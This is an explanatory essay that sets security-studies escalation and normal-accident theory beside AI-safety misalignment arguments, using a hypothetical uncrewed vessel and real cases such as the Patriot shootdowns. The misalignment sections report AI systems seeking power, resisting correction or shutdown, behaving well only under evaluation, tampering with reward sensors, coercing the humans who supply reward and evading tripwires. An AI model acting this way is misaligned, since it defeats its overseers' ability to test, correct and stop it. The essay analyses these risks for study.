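# AI loss of control treated as a problem of strategic stability and escalation

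## Two arguments about how AI could cause a catastrophe

AI loss of control means that the humans responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Two groups of writers have described how this could lead to catastrophe. Security analysts, who trained by studying nuclear crises, mostly describe an AI system that starts a war between states because it malfunctions or acts too fast for anyone to check it. AI safety researchers mostly describe misalignment, in which an AI system pursues objectives other than those its developers or operators intended. In the worst case they describe, humans lose power to the AI system itself, which could happen without a war.

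Suppose a navy patrols a disputed strait with an uncrewed vessel, and the AI system aboard fires on a rival's frigate without anyone ordering it to, killing sailors. A security analyst sees a malfunction that may start a war. The rival's government has perhaps a few hours to decide whether the shot was a mistake or the start of a larger attack, and the analyst cares more about that decision than about what went wrong in the software.

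An AI safety researcher with the same facts would ask what the system was trying to do. It may have mistaken the frigate for something else, or it may have learned in training to put destroying targets ahead of obeying orders, yet behaved well in every test. An apology and a hotline call might settle the crisis in either case, but in the second, every other vessel in the fleet would still be running a system with the same objective.

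### Stability and escalation

Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear-armed rival feels pressure to strike first or escalate, even in a crisis. War is still possible, but according to Horowitz (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, it should then come only by deliberate choice, because a government believes it has no other way to respond to a challenge to its core interests.

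Much of this depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A state that has it can wait out an ambiguous warning without losing its deterrent, while a state without it may conclude that it must use its weapons or lose them. Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, expected this pressure especially in newly nuclear states. Horowitz applies the point to AI, arguing that the more a government trusts its second strike, the less likely it is to put AI into its nuclear forces in dangerous ways.

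The RAND study defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds are therefore partly a matter of opinion, even among allies. During the war in Bosnia, Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth fighters because it thought their arrival would be highly escalatory. American commanders were already dropping 2,000-pound bombs from F-16s and saw little political difference between the two planes.

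A state can cross a threshold in three ways:

- **Deliberate escalation** is a knowing choice, made in the hope of winning or of not losing. Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British economy.
- **Inadvertent escalation** is an intended act that crosses a rival's threshold without the actor expecting it to. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen predicted that NATO, in a purely conventional war, would attack Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines, and that Moscow might then fear a disarming nuclear strike.
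- **Accidental escalation** starts from an act no leader intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorized strike. A crew bombs the wrong target, or strays across a border.

Deterrence can discourage deliberate escalation because it changes what a leader expects to gain, but it cannot stop a leader from unknowingly crossing a threshold. To reduce that risk, the RAND report recommends studying the enemy's thresholds and stating one's own. For accidents, it recommends sound rules of engagement, training and firm command, but notes that some risk will always remain.

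The shot in the strait is accidental escalation. If an admiral had approved it, expecting the rival to ignore a warning, it would have been inadvertent escalation. If the rival then knowingly widens the fight by bombing the vessel's home port, that is deliberate escalation. One war can contain all three. But whether an event counts as an accident depends on what *leaders* intended, so a shot caused by a faulty sensor and one caused by a misaligned objective fall into the same category. An analyst can therefore classify the event correctly without asking which of the two caused it, as a safety researcher would.

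### The misalignment argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Joseph Carlsmith supplied two of the standard statements of the argument. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explained why very different goals could lead to similar behavior. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built a longer case and put a probability on it. The systems Carlsmith has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. They also make and execute plans, using a model of the world good enough to show what more power over people would do for those plans. Put together and shortened, the reasoning runs like this:

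1. **Developers train capable systems instead of programming them.** They choose an architecture, a training process and a measure of success, and then search for a system that scores well. They can often build one that performs a task long before they understand how it does so.
2. **Such a system may learn a goal that nobody intended.** Imagine training a system to find its way out of mazes in which a green arrow marks every exit. It may learn to look for green arrows. Put the arrow somewhere else and it will go to the arrow, with great competence, although "reach the exit" was exactly what the developers wanted and measured.
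3. **Many different goals make power, and resistance to correction, useful.** Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any final goal if it keeps operating, keeps that goal unchanged and acquires resources. Even a system that only calculates digits of pi gets further with more computers, and gets nowhere once somebody switches it off.
4. **Testing may miss the problem.** A system that understands its situation has a reason to behave well under evaluation, because good behavior leads to deployment. Carlsmith cites a simple precedent from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria set a program to delete digital organisms that replicated too fast in a test environment, and the organisms evolved to stop replicating when they were in it. When Ofria randomized the test's inputs, they evolved a way to slip through some of the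 time.
5. **Humans may permanently lose control.** People deploy the system because it is useful and seems safe. It gains power in ways they did not intend and becomes harder to stop as it does so. If this happens on a large enough scale, humanity ends up disempowered for good.

On this account, misaligned behavior is unintended but competent. Carlsmith compares it to a heat-seeking missile that pursues the wrong target, as opposed to a nuclear plant that melts down. Most misaligned behavior would not threaten anyone's future. An AI system that runs an electrical grid might have a flawed objective that leads it, in certain storms, to supply one town and not another. This behavior is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but the system does not try to gain or keep power. The vessel in the strait could be a similar case. A bad targeting objective would make it misaligned, but it would still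 be far from the argument's last step unless it also resisted recall.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the step from having a wrong goal to pursuing power. Carlsmith treats that step as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might produce systems that plan toward a bad objective but never consider plans that involve seizing anything. This would be very good news, but such a system would have to keep overlooking an option that is obvious from its own model of the world.

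Another objection is that many intelligent humans don't much want power. Carlsmith answers that few people set out to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Often the effort and risk hold people back, and both would be smaller for a much more capable agent. This reply is only partly sufficient, because ethical restraint also holds people back, and whether training can instil something like it in an AI is the point in dispute.

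Bostrom adds that agents competing with others of similar strength may not find further expansion worthwhile, and that we can know an agent has reason to acquire resources without being able to predict how it will do so. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route at about 5% by 2070. A year later he raised it to more than 10%, though he called the estimate subjective and highly unstable.

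### The escalation argument

Researchers recast AI risk in terms of accidents and crises largely between 2016 and 2021. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) applied to weapons Charles Perrow's idea of the normal accident, a failure to be expected in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* the same year. Later works included Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019), *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues, and Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner's *AI Accidents* (2021).

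These works differ in emphasis, but a common argument connects them:

1. **Militaries adopt unreliable AI under competition.** Each fears that a rival will gain the advantage first. Early in the life of a technology, users also tend to believe that it works better than it does.
2. **The AI fails, or it speeds up decisions.** It may meet conditions its designers did not foresee, or an enemy may hack it. It may also work as designed, but so quickly that officers have no time to question what it recommends.
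3. **A rival misreads the result.** The rival's leaders cannot inspect the software. They see a burning frigate, or forces that react within seconds, and may take a fault for an attack.
4. **War follows.** The rival retaliates, and the other side answers. If either doubts that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, the pressure to use them early grows.

No step here requires a machine with goals of its own; a poor image classifier would be enough. Scharre and Horowitz both limited their analyses deliberately. Scharre sets artificial general intelligence aside in a footnote, noting that it might bring more serious challenges and citing Bostrom's later book on superintelligence. Horowitz considers only algorithms that complete a specific task.

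The escalation argument does depend on human decisions. The RAND study calls it almost axiomatic that weapons do not escalate by themselves and that people use them to escalate. Technology matters in this account because faster, longer-range and more lethal forces can cross thresholds sooner. The shot in the strait leads to war only if a government decides to hit back, and it could decide not to.

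Horowitz writes that the integration of AI into nuclear forces is at too early a stage for an empirical assessment. Much of the literature also assumes that states will handle uncertainty badly, but they might trust algorithms with less because they know them to be unreliable, and militaries are often conservative about new equipment. The later steps have a longer record of evidence, none of which involves AI. The RAND study came about because escalation ran out of control in a 2004 Air Force war game and surprised both players and controllers, as had happened in several major games before it. Such games are decent evidence that professionals misjudge where the other side's thresholds lie, though they are weak evidence of how governments behave when cities are at stake.

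In both arguments, competition leads people to deploy dangerous AI systems, but the systems differ. In the escalation argument, militaries field systems that do not work well enough. Carlsmith worries less about these, because a product with obvious failures, such as a household robot that kills the cat, will not sell. He worries more about a system that performs well enough to be attractive in a market or a war but has the wrong objectives. A general who demands better performance before deployment therefore reduces the first danger but may do nothing about the second.

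### Whose control, and over what

"Loss of control" can mean a commander's loss of control over a weapon. Scharre uses the phrase for any situation in which an autonomous system no longer behaves as its human operator intends. To have control, the operator must be able to predict what the system will do, including when it will fail, and correct it when it does fail. The operator of a fully autonomous weapon cannot step in soon enough, so control depends almost entirely on prediction. The loss of control may be terrible, but it is usually short. In the extreme case, the weapon keeps hitting the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

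Loss of control can also mean that leaders lose control over a crisis, even though every weapon may work perfectly. The RAND researchers doubt that anyone ever controls escalation in the ordinary sense, because any party to a conflict can add to it, so they prefer to speak of managing it. They also reasonably object to the image of a ladder of escalation, because nobody goes up a ladder by accident. They instead compare escalation to a climber crossing a treacherous slope, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

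Loss of control can also mean humanity's permanent loss of control over AI, which is the outcome in Carlsmith's argument and could happen without a shot being fired. In the strait incident, a commander might lose control of one vessel for four minutes, and two governments might lose control of events for a week, without any change in humanity's overall control over AI.

Official usage does little to separate these meanings. In a survey of definitions for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found American defense documents that apply "loss of control" to an adversary taking over a nuclear weapon, to stolen information and to near-misses in air combat. Definitions written for AI differ on whether control can be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for that possibility, while the *International AI Safety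 Report* describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the result of that survey, proposes three degrees instead of a single definition. The authors reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and placed them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

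| Degree | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain, and below the economic threshold the US government uses for national-level events |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent events, such as human extinction |

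The scale classifies events by their outcomes, whatever their cause. Stix and colleagues accept both misalignment and "pure malfunctions" as triggers, so the shot in the strait would probably count as a deviation if the rival accepted an apology and as bounded loss of control if a regional war followed, regardless of what goal the vessel's software had. They exclude human disempowerment because its nature is uncertain, so the three degrees have no settled place for the future Carlsmith set out to assess, in which people survive but never recover power from AI systems.

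## How kinds of machine-learning failure became "AI accidents"

Security analysts took their general theory of accidents from Charles Perrow's 1984 work on nuclear plants, ships and other industrial machinery. They needed newer work to describe failures inside machine-learning systems, and AI safety researchers supplied it.

Developers usually measure success in training with a formula, which researchers call the objective function, or the reward when the system learns by acting. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined an accident as unintended and harmful behavior that emerges when developers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other mistakes in implementing machine learning. It sorted accidents by where the process went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example.

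The objective may be wrong. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes might close its eyes, and one that earns reward only for speed might knock over a vase. Developers may also know what they want but be unable to check often enough whether the robot is doing it. The robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep lost cellphones, but nobody has time to judge every item it picks up. Even with the right objective, a robot that has learned poorly might use a wet mop on an electrical outlet or harsh factory cleaners in an office.

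The authors deliberately chose such everyday examples. Much of the public discussion of accidents had been about superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives, and the authors thought those scenarios invited speculation and weren't needed to make the point. Safety researchers therefore began some of the narrowing that critics later found in the policy literature.

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then organised the list. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small simulated worlds that each had a reward the agent could see and a hidden performance function that measured what the designers wanted. They called a problem one of specification if the two differed, and one of robustness if the two were the same but the agent could still go wrong. The following year Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added a third heading, assurance, in the first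 post of a new DeepMind blog, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*.

The three headings reached policymakers mainly through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. Arnold and Toner (2021) organized their brief, *AI Accidents*, around the headings and credited Ortega, Maini and the DeepMind team. CSET also published *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of explanatory briefs organized the same way.

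### One radar classifier, three ways to fail

Suppose the uncrewed vessel in the strait carries a classifier, a program that labels radar contacts as hostile or harmless. The navy trained the classifier on peacetime recordings and is now using it in a crisis.

In a specification failure, the system is, in Arnold and Toner's words, "trying to achieve something subtly different from what the designer or operator intended". *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes what the designers want (the ideal specification), the stand-in they write down (the design specification) and what the system does (the revealed specification). Its best-known example is a system steering a boat in a racing video game. The designers wrote down "earn points" as the goal, and the system learned to circle in a harbor, repeatedly setting the boat on fire, because this earned more points than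 finishing the race.

The right objective is no easier to specify for the radar. Suppose one contact in 10,000 in the recordings is hostile. If the designers score the classifier on accuracy, it can get 99.99% by calling everything harmless. So they penalize a missed attack a thousand times as heavily as a false alarm. The classifier now does best by flagging any contact whose probability *p* of being hostile satisfies 1,000*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* above about 0.1%. That threshold is sensible if a flag wakes an officer. But if a later upgrade connects the flag to a gun, the vessel may fire on ships that are almost certainly harmless, because nobody included the harm of killing their crews in the formula.

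A robustness failure occurs when a system receives an input it cannot handle, often because the input differs from the training data. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a speech recognition system that is trained on clean recordings and does very badly on noisy ones, yet often remains highly confident in its mistakes. In Arnold and Toner's military scenario, an American missile-defense system mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors. China's early-warning radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. An enemy can also cause a robustness failure deliberately. In another scenario, insurgents steal the code of a targeting system, work out which painted patterns it classifies as "enemy", and paint them on the roofs of school buses.

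In a crisis, the peacetime classifier would meet plenty of unfamiliar input. Warships may sail in new formations, switch to radar modes they had kept secret and jam the vessel's sensors, while the fishing fleet stays at home. Amodei and colleagues describe one statistical remedy, which is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new conditions. Each example *x* gets the weight *p\**(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. But if the recordings contain very few contacts like those in a crisis, a few examples get enormous weights and the resulting estimate is nearly useless.

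The method also assumes that the same input means the same thing in both settings, which is the worse problem for a navy. In the training data, every frigate that approached fast and turned away late may have been on exercise. In a crisis the same track could be an attack, so more peacetime recordings would not help much. Amodei and colleagues point out that nobody can test the assumption in advance, so a system that relies on it may fail silently.

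An assurance failure means that people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Engineers could exhaustively test many older automated systems, or prove mathematically that the systems would stay within bounds. A modern AI system may perform billions of calculations for each action. Arnold and Toner note that checking a sample of its decisions shows how it behaves on average but gives no confidence about extreme cases. In one of their scenarios, software that directs ambulances starts sending them all to a few hospitals in Queens on New Year's Day. The dispatchers notice but let it continue because its odd decisions have turned out well before.

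The officer watching the vessel from shore sees the word "hostile" and a confidence of 97%. The display looks the same as it did on a hundred quiet nights, and it does not show that this contact is unlike any training example. If the gun fires two seconds later, the officer could not have stopped it even with a warning.

One shot could involve all three faults, but each needs a separate repair. Better data would not correct the cost formula, and correcting the formula would not make the display more informative.

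### What came across and what shrank

The concepts of brittleness and opacity passed from machine-learning research into writing on "AI accidents" almost unchanged. CSET's overview for the *Key Concepts* series notes that engineers can guarantee an extremely low chance of failure in aircraft control, but that no similar guarantees exist for modern machine learning. *AI Accidents* also says that people can see little of a system's inner workings. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), written by and for machine-learning researchers, similarly calls current systems brittle in the face of real-world complexity.

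CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021) records a panel on steps that rivals can take to lower the risk of unintended war. Toner called it an "open secret" that the machine-learning systems of the day were very good at recommending films but "absolutely terrible" wherever the outcome really mattered. Scharre, the moderator, had heard more from the Pentagon about hacking than about safety. Horowitz thought the Pentagon understood the problem better than people assumed, citing the many unsafe things it had not deployed. But he agreed that no algorithm could have trained on everything that might happen in a battle.

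More was lost when failures caused by a wrong objective became "AI accidents." Amodei and colleagues trace bad objectives to general causes and reject the idea that they are just the failures of individual designers. One cause is that an agent sees only part of the world it is supposed to change. Another is that a good measure stops being good once a system optimizes it hard. A cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach, for example, may pour bleach down the drain. They also describe the learning system as having an adversarial relationship with its own reward. An agent that finds an easy way to collect reward will not be inclined to stop. It might tamper with the sensor that computes the score, and if a human supplies the reward, it has an incentive to coerce that human. They suggest planting deliberate weaknesses as trip wires to catch such behavior, but add that a sufficiently capable agent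 might recognize and avoid them.

*AI Accidents* contains very little of this. The closest example is a story about a chip factory whose software has the goal of minimizing unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software overheats the plant's lithography machines, each worth more than $100 million, because without chips the packaging line never starts and so never has an outage. The misalignment argument is about this kind of competent pursuit of a bad goal. But the story ends when the machines melt, and the software does not conceal its plan or keep the managers from changing its instructions.

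Arnold and Toner write in a single sentence that an AI system might actively resist control, either by design or because it learned to in training. In the scenario that follows, modeled on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an autopilot dampens the pilots' inputs because engineers built it to, but they give no example of learned resistance.

Only two of the brief's 12 scenarios, the Bering Strait glare and the painted school buses, involve armed forces, and both are robustness failures. The examples of wrong objectives involve a power company, navigation apps and the chip factory. A defense official could easily conclude that the military's problem is bad input.

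Arnold and Toner recommend a shared database of accidents and near misses, more money for safety research, a national facility for testing AI systems, and cooperation across borders, possibly including China. These measures are reasonable for faults that recur and are visible, but they would do less about a system that behaves well because it can tell it is being tested.

CSET is not responsible for all of this. Carlsmith's maze-runner learned to chase green arrows even though it received the right reward. DeepMind's sorting rule puts it under robustness, together with the glare on the horizon, because its reward matched what the designers wanted. Technical researchers also treated objectives as something they could get right with enough work. For example, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) assumes that a system can learn its users' intentions accurately enough.

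Rudner and Toner's paper expresses more concern than the accident brief. They warn most about subtle misspecifications that no test reveals and that cause harm slowly, and they admit that no existing method guarantees a system will do what its designers want. They advise officials to ask what objective a system has and what perverse behavior it might encourage. They also say specification problems are unlikely to cause major harm while machine learning is limited to simple, narrow uses. That limit fairly described most systems in December 2021, but ChatGPT appeared eleven months later, and general-purpose systems have since moved well beyond those uses.

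At least some security writers noticed the gap. An article in HSToday, a trade publication on homeland security, argued that attention had to expand beyond accidents and misuse to how the systems themselves make decisions, because their objectives can be "mis-specified, learned incorrectly, or executed in unexpected ways".

### The argument over the word

The word "accident" is useful in government because officials know how to respond to accidents by investigating, keeping records and changing the rules. Arnold and Toner could point to the US National Transportation Safety Board's aviation database as a model for the one they proposed. Officials can also use the word without taking a view on whether software can want anything, so one who finds superintelligence absurd can still fund research on systems that pursue the wrong objectives. The word suits engineers too. In an interview with 80,000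 Hours, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind compared AI safety to the safety of a bridge, which is the responsibility of everyone who builds it.

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word "accident" plays down developers' responsibility, because it makes a catastrophe sound unforeseeable when they knew the risk and took it anyway. Several readers disagreed. Rohin Shah observed that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and Steven Byrnes noted that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. They seem to be right about how industry uses the word. Rob Bensinger objected that "accident" sounds minor, since people also use it for breaking a plate.

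Krueger later explained that the main objection was to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only two options. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, had already described a case that fits neither, AI's effect on nuclear deterrence. If better sensors and software let one state track another's missile submarines, the other state may begin to doubt its second-strike capability, which weakens strategic stability even though everything has worked as intended.

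The word "accident" fits misalignment poorly, mainly because an accident interrupts normal operation. The glare over the Bering Strait does this, so "accident" describes it well. But the chip-factory software was operating normally when it destroyed the machines, and a more capable version would have found the same plan sooner. Accidents also usually end. After a plane crash, investigators collect the wreckage and engineers fix the remaining aircraft. This works only if somebody notices that something has gone wrong and the system accepts the repair.

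## Normal-accident theory applied to military AI

Charles Perrow doubted that fixing the causes of past accidents could make certain systems safe. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which began with a leaky seal. Moisture from the seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in the emergency system closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. The reactor overheated and shut down. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but stuck open, and its indicator light had also failed.

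All these faults were present within 13 seconds. As Scharre recounts, the operators had some 2,000 alarms in the control room. They found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes.

Perrow argued that two conditions together make such accidents inevitable:

- **Interactive complexity** means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand.
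- **Tight coupling** means that there is, in Perrow's words, "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

Tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling favors central control because small mishaps grow quickly, while complexity favors letting the people on the spot decide because they know how the equipment behaves. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because the risk is built into the system, though they may still be rare.

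Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can fail or affect the parts around it. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in Michigan's Fermi reactor broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown at Chernobyl. Perrow concluded that society should radically redesign some systems and shut others down.

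Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, called Perrow's view too pessimistic. They agreed with him about backups but pointed out that engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident, since lifeboats help whatever causes a ship to sink. This argument works well for ships but is harder to apply to weapons, because militaries often automate them to remove delay.

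### Can a good organization prevent them?

A rival school of researchers set out to explain how some organizations do dangerous work for decades with few disasters. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others, and called them high-reliability organizations. Understanding Society's blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists traits these organizations are supposed to share, such as leaders who put safety first, authority to act for the people closest to a problem, constant training, and learning from near misses.

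The US Navy's submarine service is a military example. Scharre reports that it lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. The Navy then began SUBSAFE, a program that controls design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 the Navy had lost only one more submarine, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. But Scharre thinks it would be effectively impossible to hold every unit with autonomous weapons, in many countries, to that standard.

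Dulac and colleagues object that the organizations in these studies had an easier task than it seems. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so they can correct a mistake before it spreads. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather. If Dulac and colleagues are right, the studies show that loosely coupled systems can be safe, as Perrow's theory predicts.

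In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. None of these weapons had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, which at first seemed to favor the high-reliability school. But Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found a number of previously unknown near-accidents.

In 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar there as a backup, so that the crew could report whether an attack had silenced the radar. The plane that crashed was on this duty. If it had hit the radar, both would have gone silent at once, just as in an attack.

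Sagan concluded that backups often produce hidden common failures, and that organizations learn too little from near misses because their members protect narrower interests. Near misses are ambiguous evidence, since a high-reliability theorist can credit the organization with preventing an accident. The findings about learning are harder to explain away, because high-reliability theory relies on organizations to learn from their mistakes. Sagan still did not think the military was incompetent, and judged that it had performed better than people should have expected, though worse than they knew.

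### One fault in forty vessels

Scharre applied the theory to autonomous weapons by asking how much damage a weapon can do after it starts to fail and before a human regains control. That damage depends on the weapon's warhead, ammunition, speed of fire and range, and on how long people need to react. The HARM missile, for example, flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that the aircrew has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys radars by crashing into them, can search for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same targeting fault, the Harpy would be more likely to hit the wrong target.

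Copies of the same software also tend to fail together. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed across the Pacific, the onboard computers failed on all of them as they crossed the international date line.

Suppose the navy in the strait has 40 uncrewed vessels, all running the same software, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of mistaking a new type of coast guard cutter for a missile boat. A second fleet has 40 human gunnery officers, each with a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of making the same mistake. If every vessel meets such a cutter, the expected number that open fire is 0.04 (40 × 0.001) in both fleets. But the uncrewed vessels either all fire or all hold fire, so there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that all 40 fire. In the second fleet, the chance that two or more officers make the mistake is only about 1 in 1,300, and the chance that all 40 do is practically zero.

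If each of 40 vessels fires a missile every 30 seconds and headquarters needs three minutes to stop them, a mistaken officer on one vessel fires six missiles, while faulty software shared by all 40 fires 240. To the rival, 40 vessels firing at once would look very much like an ordered attack. Scharre prefers to keep a human in the loop to approve each shot. This loosens the coupling, because one error no longer leads automatically to the next.

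Real officers do not make mistakes as independently as this, because they share training, doctrine and displays.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defense system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it had to stop ballistic missiles and defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged its missile defense a substantial success because it engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles, and Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack rather than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

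In the early hours of March 23, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait:

1. Patriot's software classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile.
2. The identification system, which lets friendly aircraft answer a coded signal, failed to correct the error.
3. The crew had about a minute to decide. The Register (2004) quoted a British finding that such troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognize the plane.
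4. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

Soon afterwards a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy battery and destroyed the radar, though nobody died. The Army had by then put its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing, but on April 2 another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18:

1. The battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars.
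2. The operator switched the battery from standby to "ready" in order to prepare for an engagement.
3. The battery was in automatic-fire mode, so it fired at once. The operator either did not know this or had forgotten it.
4. Patriot hit the F/A-18, killing its pilot. Army investigators could not explain why the interceptor had gone for that plane.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counted 11 American Patriot engagements, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. The failure rate per encounter was tiny, because Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A weapon that is right in 99.99% of encounters still makes 100 mistakes in every million, so testers could easily find a low failure rate too reassuring.

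The F/A-18 case fits Perrow's theory well, because several faults combined in a way that would have been hard to foresee. The Tornado case fits less well, because tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, and the Army had neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. The identification system had also performed badly in many exercises.

The high-reliability school can cite the crews' culture and training as evidence. Hawley found a culture of "trusting the system without question", an example of automation bias. The Army admitted in a briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had weakened crews' other skills. But Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, since they had largely done what the Army trained them to do. He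 traced their errors to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

### Decisions made before anyone used the system

In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that Perrow's followers and the high-reliability school both concentrate on what happens once a military is using a system and neglect how it bought and developed the software. American contractors have typically followed a "waterfall" model, in which they fix the requirements, then design, build and test the software in sequence. Users comment mainly at the end, when changes are expensive. As a result, displays may be confusing, developers may never learn how people will actually use the system, and known dangers may remain.

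The American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacker. Ding traces this partly to a 1970s argument at RCA, the company that built Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an engineer there, had pushed for a display that showed how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper during combat.

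Another possible cause fits Perrow's theory better. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have been told that the aircraft was descending. Ding replies that developers should have foreseen this danger and added an alert. The Navy's 153-page investigation never mentioned RCA.

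Ding's method is process tracing, which means working out what each theory would lead us to find in a case and then checking the record. The best evidence for Ding's theory would be a known danger that came from the development process, did not add complexity and could not have been removed by training. The sources include declassified documents, an archived forum on computer risks, and interviews with contractors and officials. Besides the Vincennes and Patriot, Ding studied two cases:

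- In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen controls had confused the crew about which station was steering. The designers had not consulted the Navy's own specialists in how people use equipment.
- In 2021 the Air Force planned evacuation flights from Kabul with software from its own unit, Kessel Run, which develops its tools in short cycles with constant comments from users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team made several fixes within 12 hours.

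The three accidents are a fair test because other writers had used them to illustrate the older theories. They give good reason to think that earlier feedback would have helped, but they cannot show that the waterfall model raises the accident rate, because it was also the usual way to build military software that never killed anyone. The Kabul case is a single success over 17 days, and it involved planning software, not a weapon. Ding accepts that limit and doubts that continuous updates would suit nuclear command.

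### How well the theory fits AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems meet both of Perrow's conditions, interactive complexity and tight coupling, perhaps more fully than nuclear plants do. Their opacity makes them complex, and networked systems may act too fast for a supervisor to stop them. Operators may not recognize a near miss, because nobody knows what one would look like. Automatic monitors and tripwires add parts that can fail unnoticed.

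Competition makes accidents harder to prevent because rivals in a war do not share lessons as airlines do, and their systems may interact unpredictably, as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash. Maas proposed making systems slower or easier to understand, varying their designs so that they do not all fail together, and sharing incident reports, but he called these ideas largely speculative. As an example of varied designs, if the fleet of 40 vessels ran four independently built classifiers, one fault might affect ten vessels instead of all of them.

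Normal-accident theory suits AI because it explains how harm can happen without bad intent. Perrow blamed the Three Mile Island accident on the system rather than its operators. Dulac and colleagues add that an accident can happen without a broken part, because working parts can interact dangerously.

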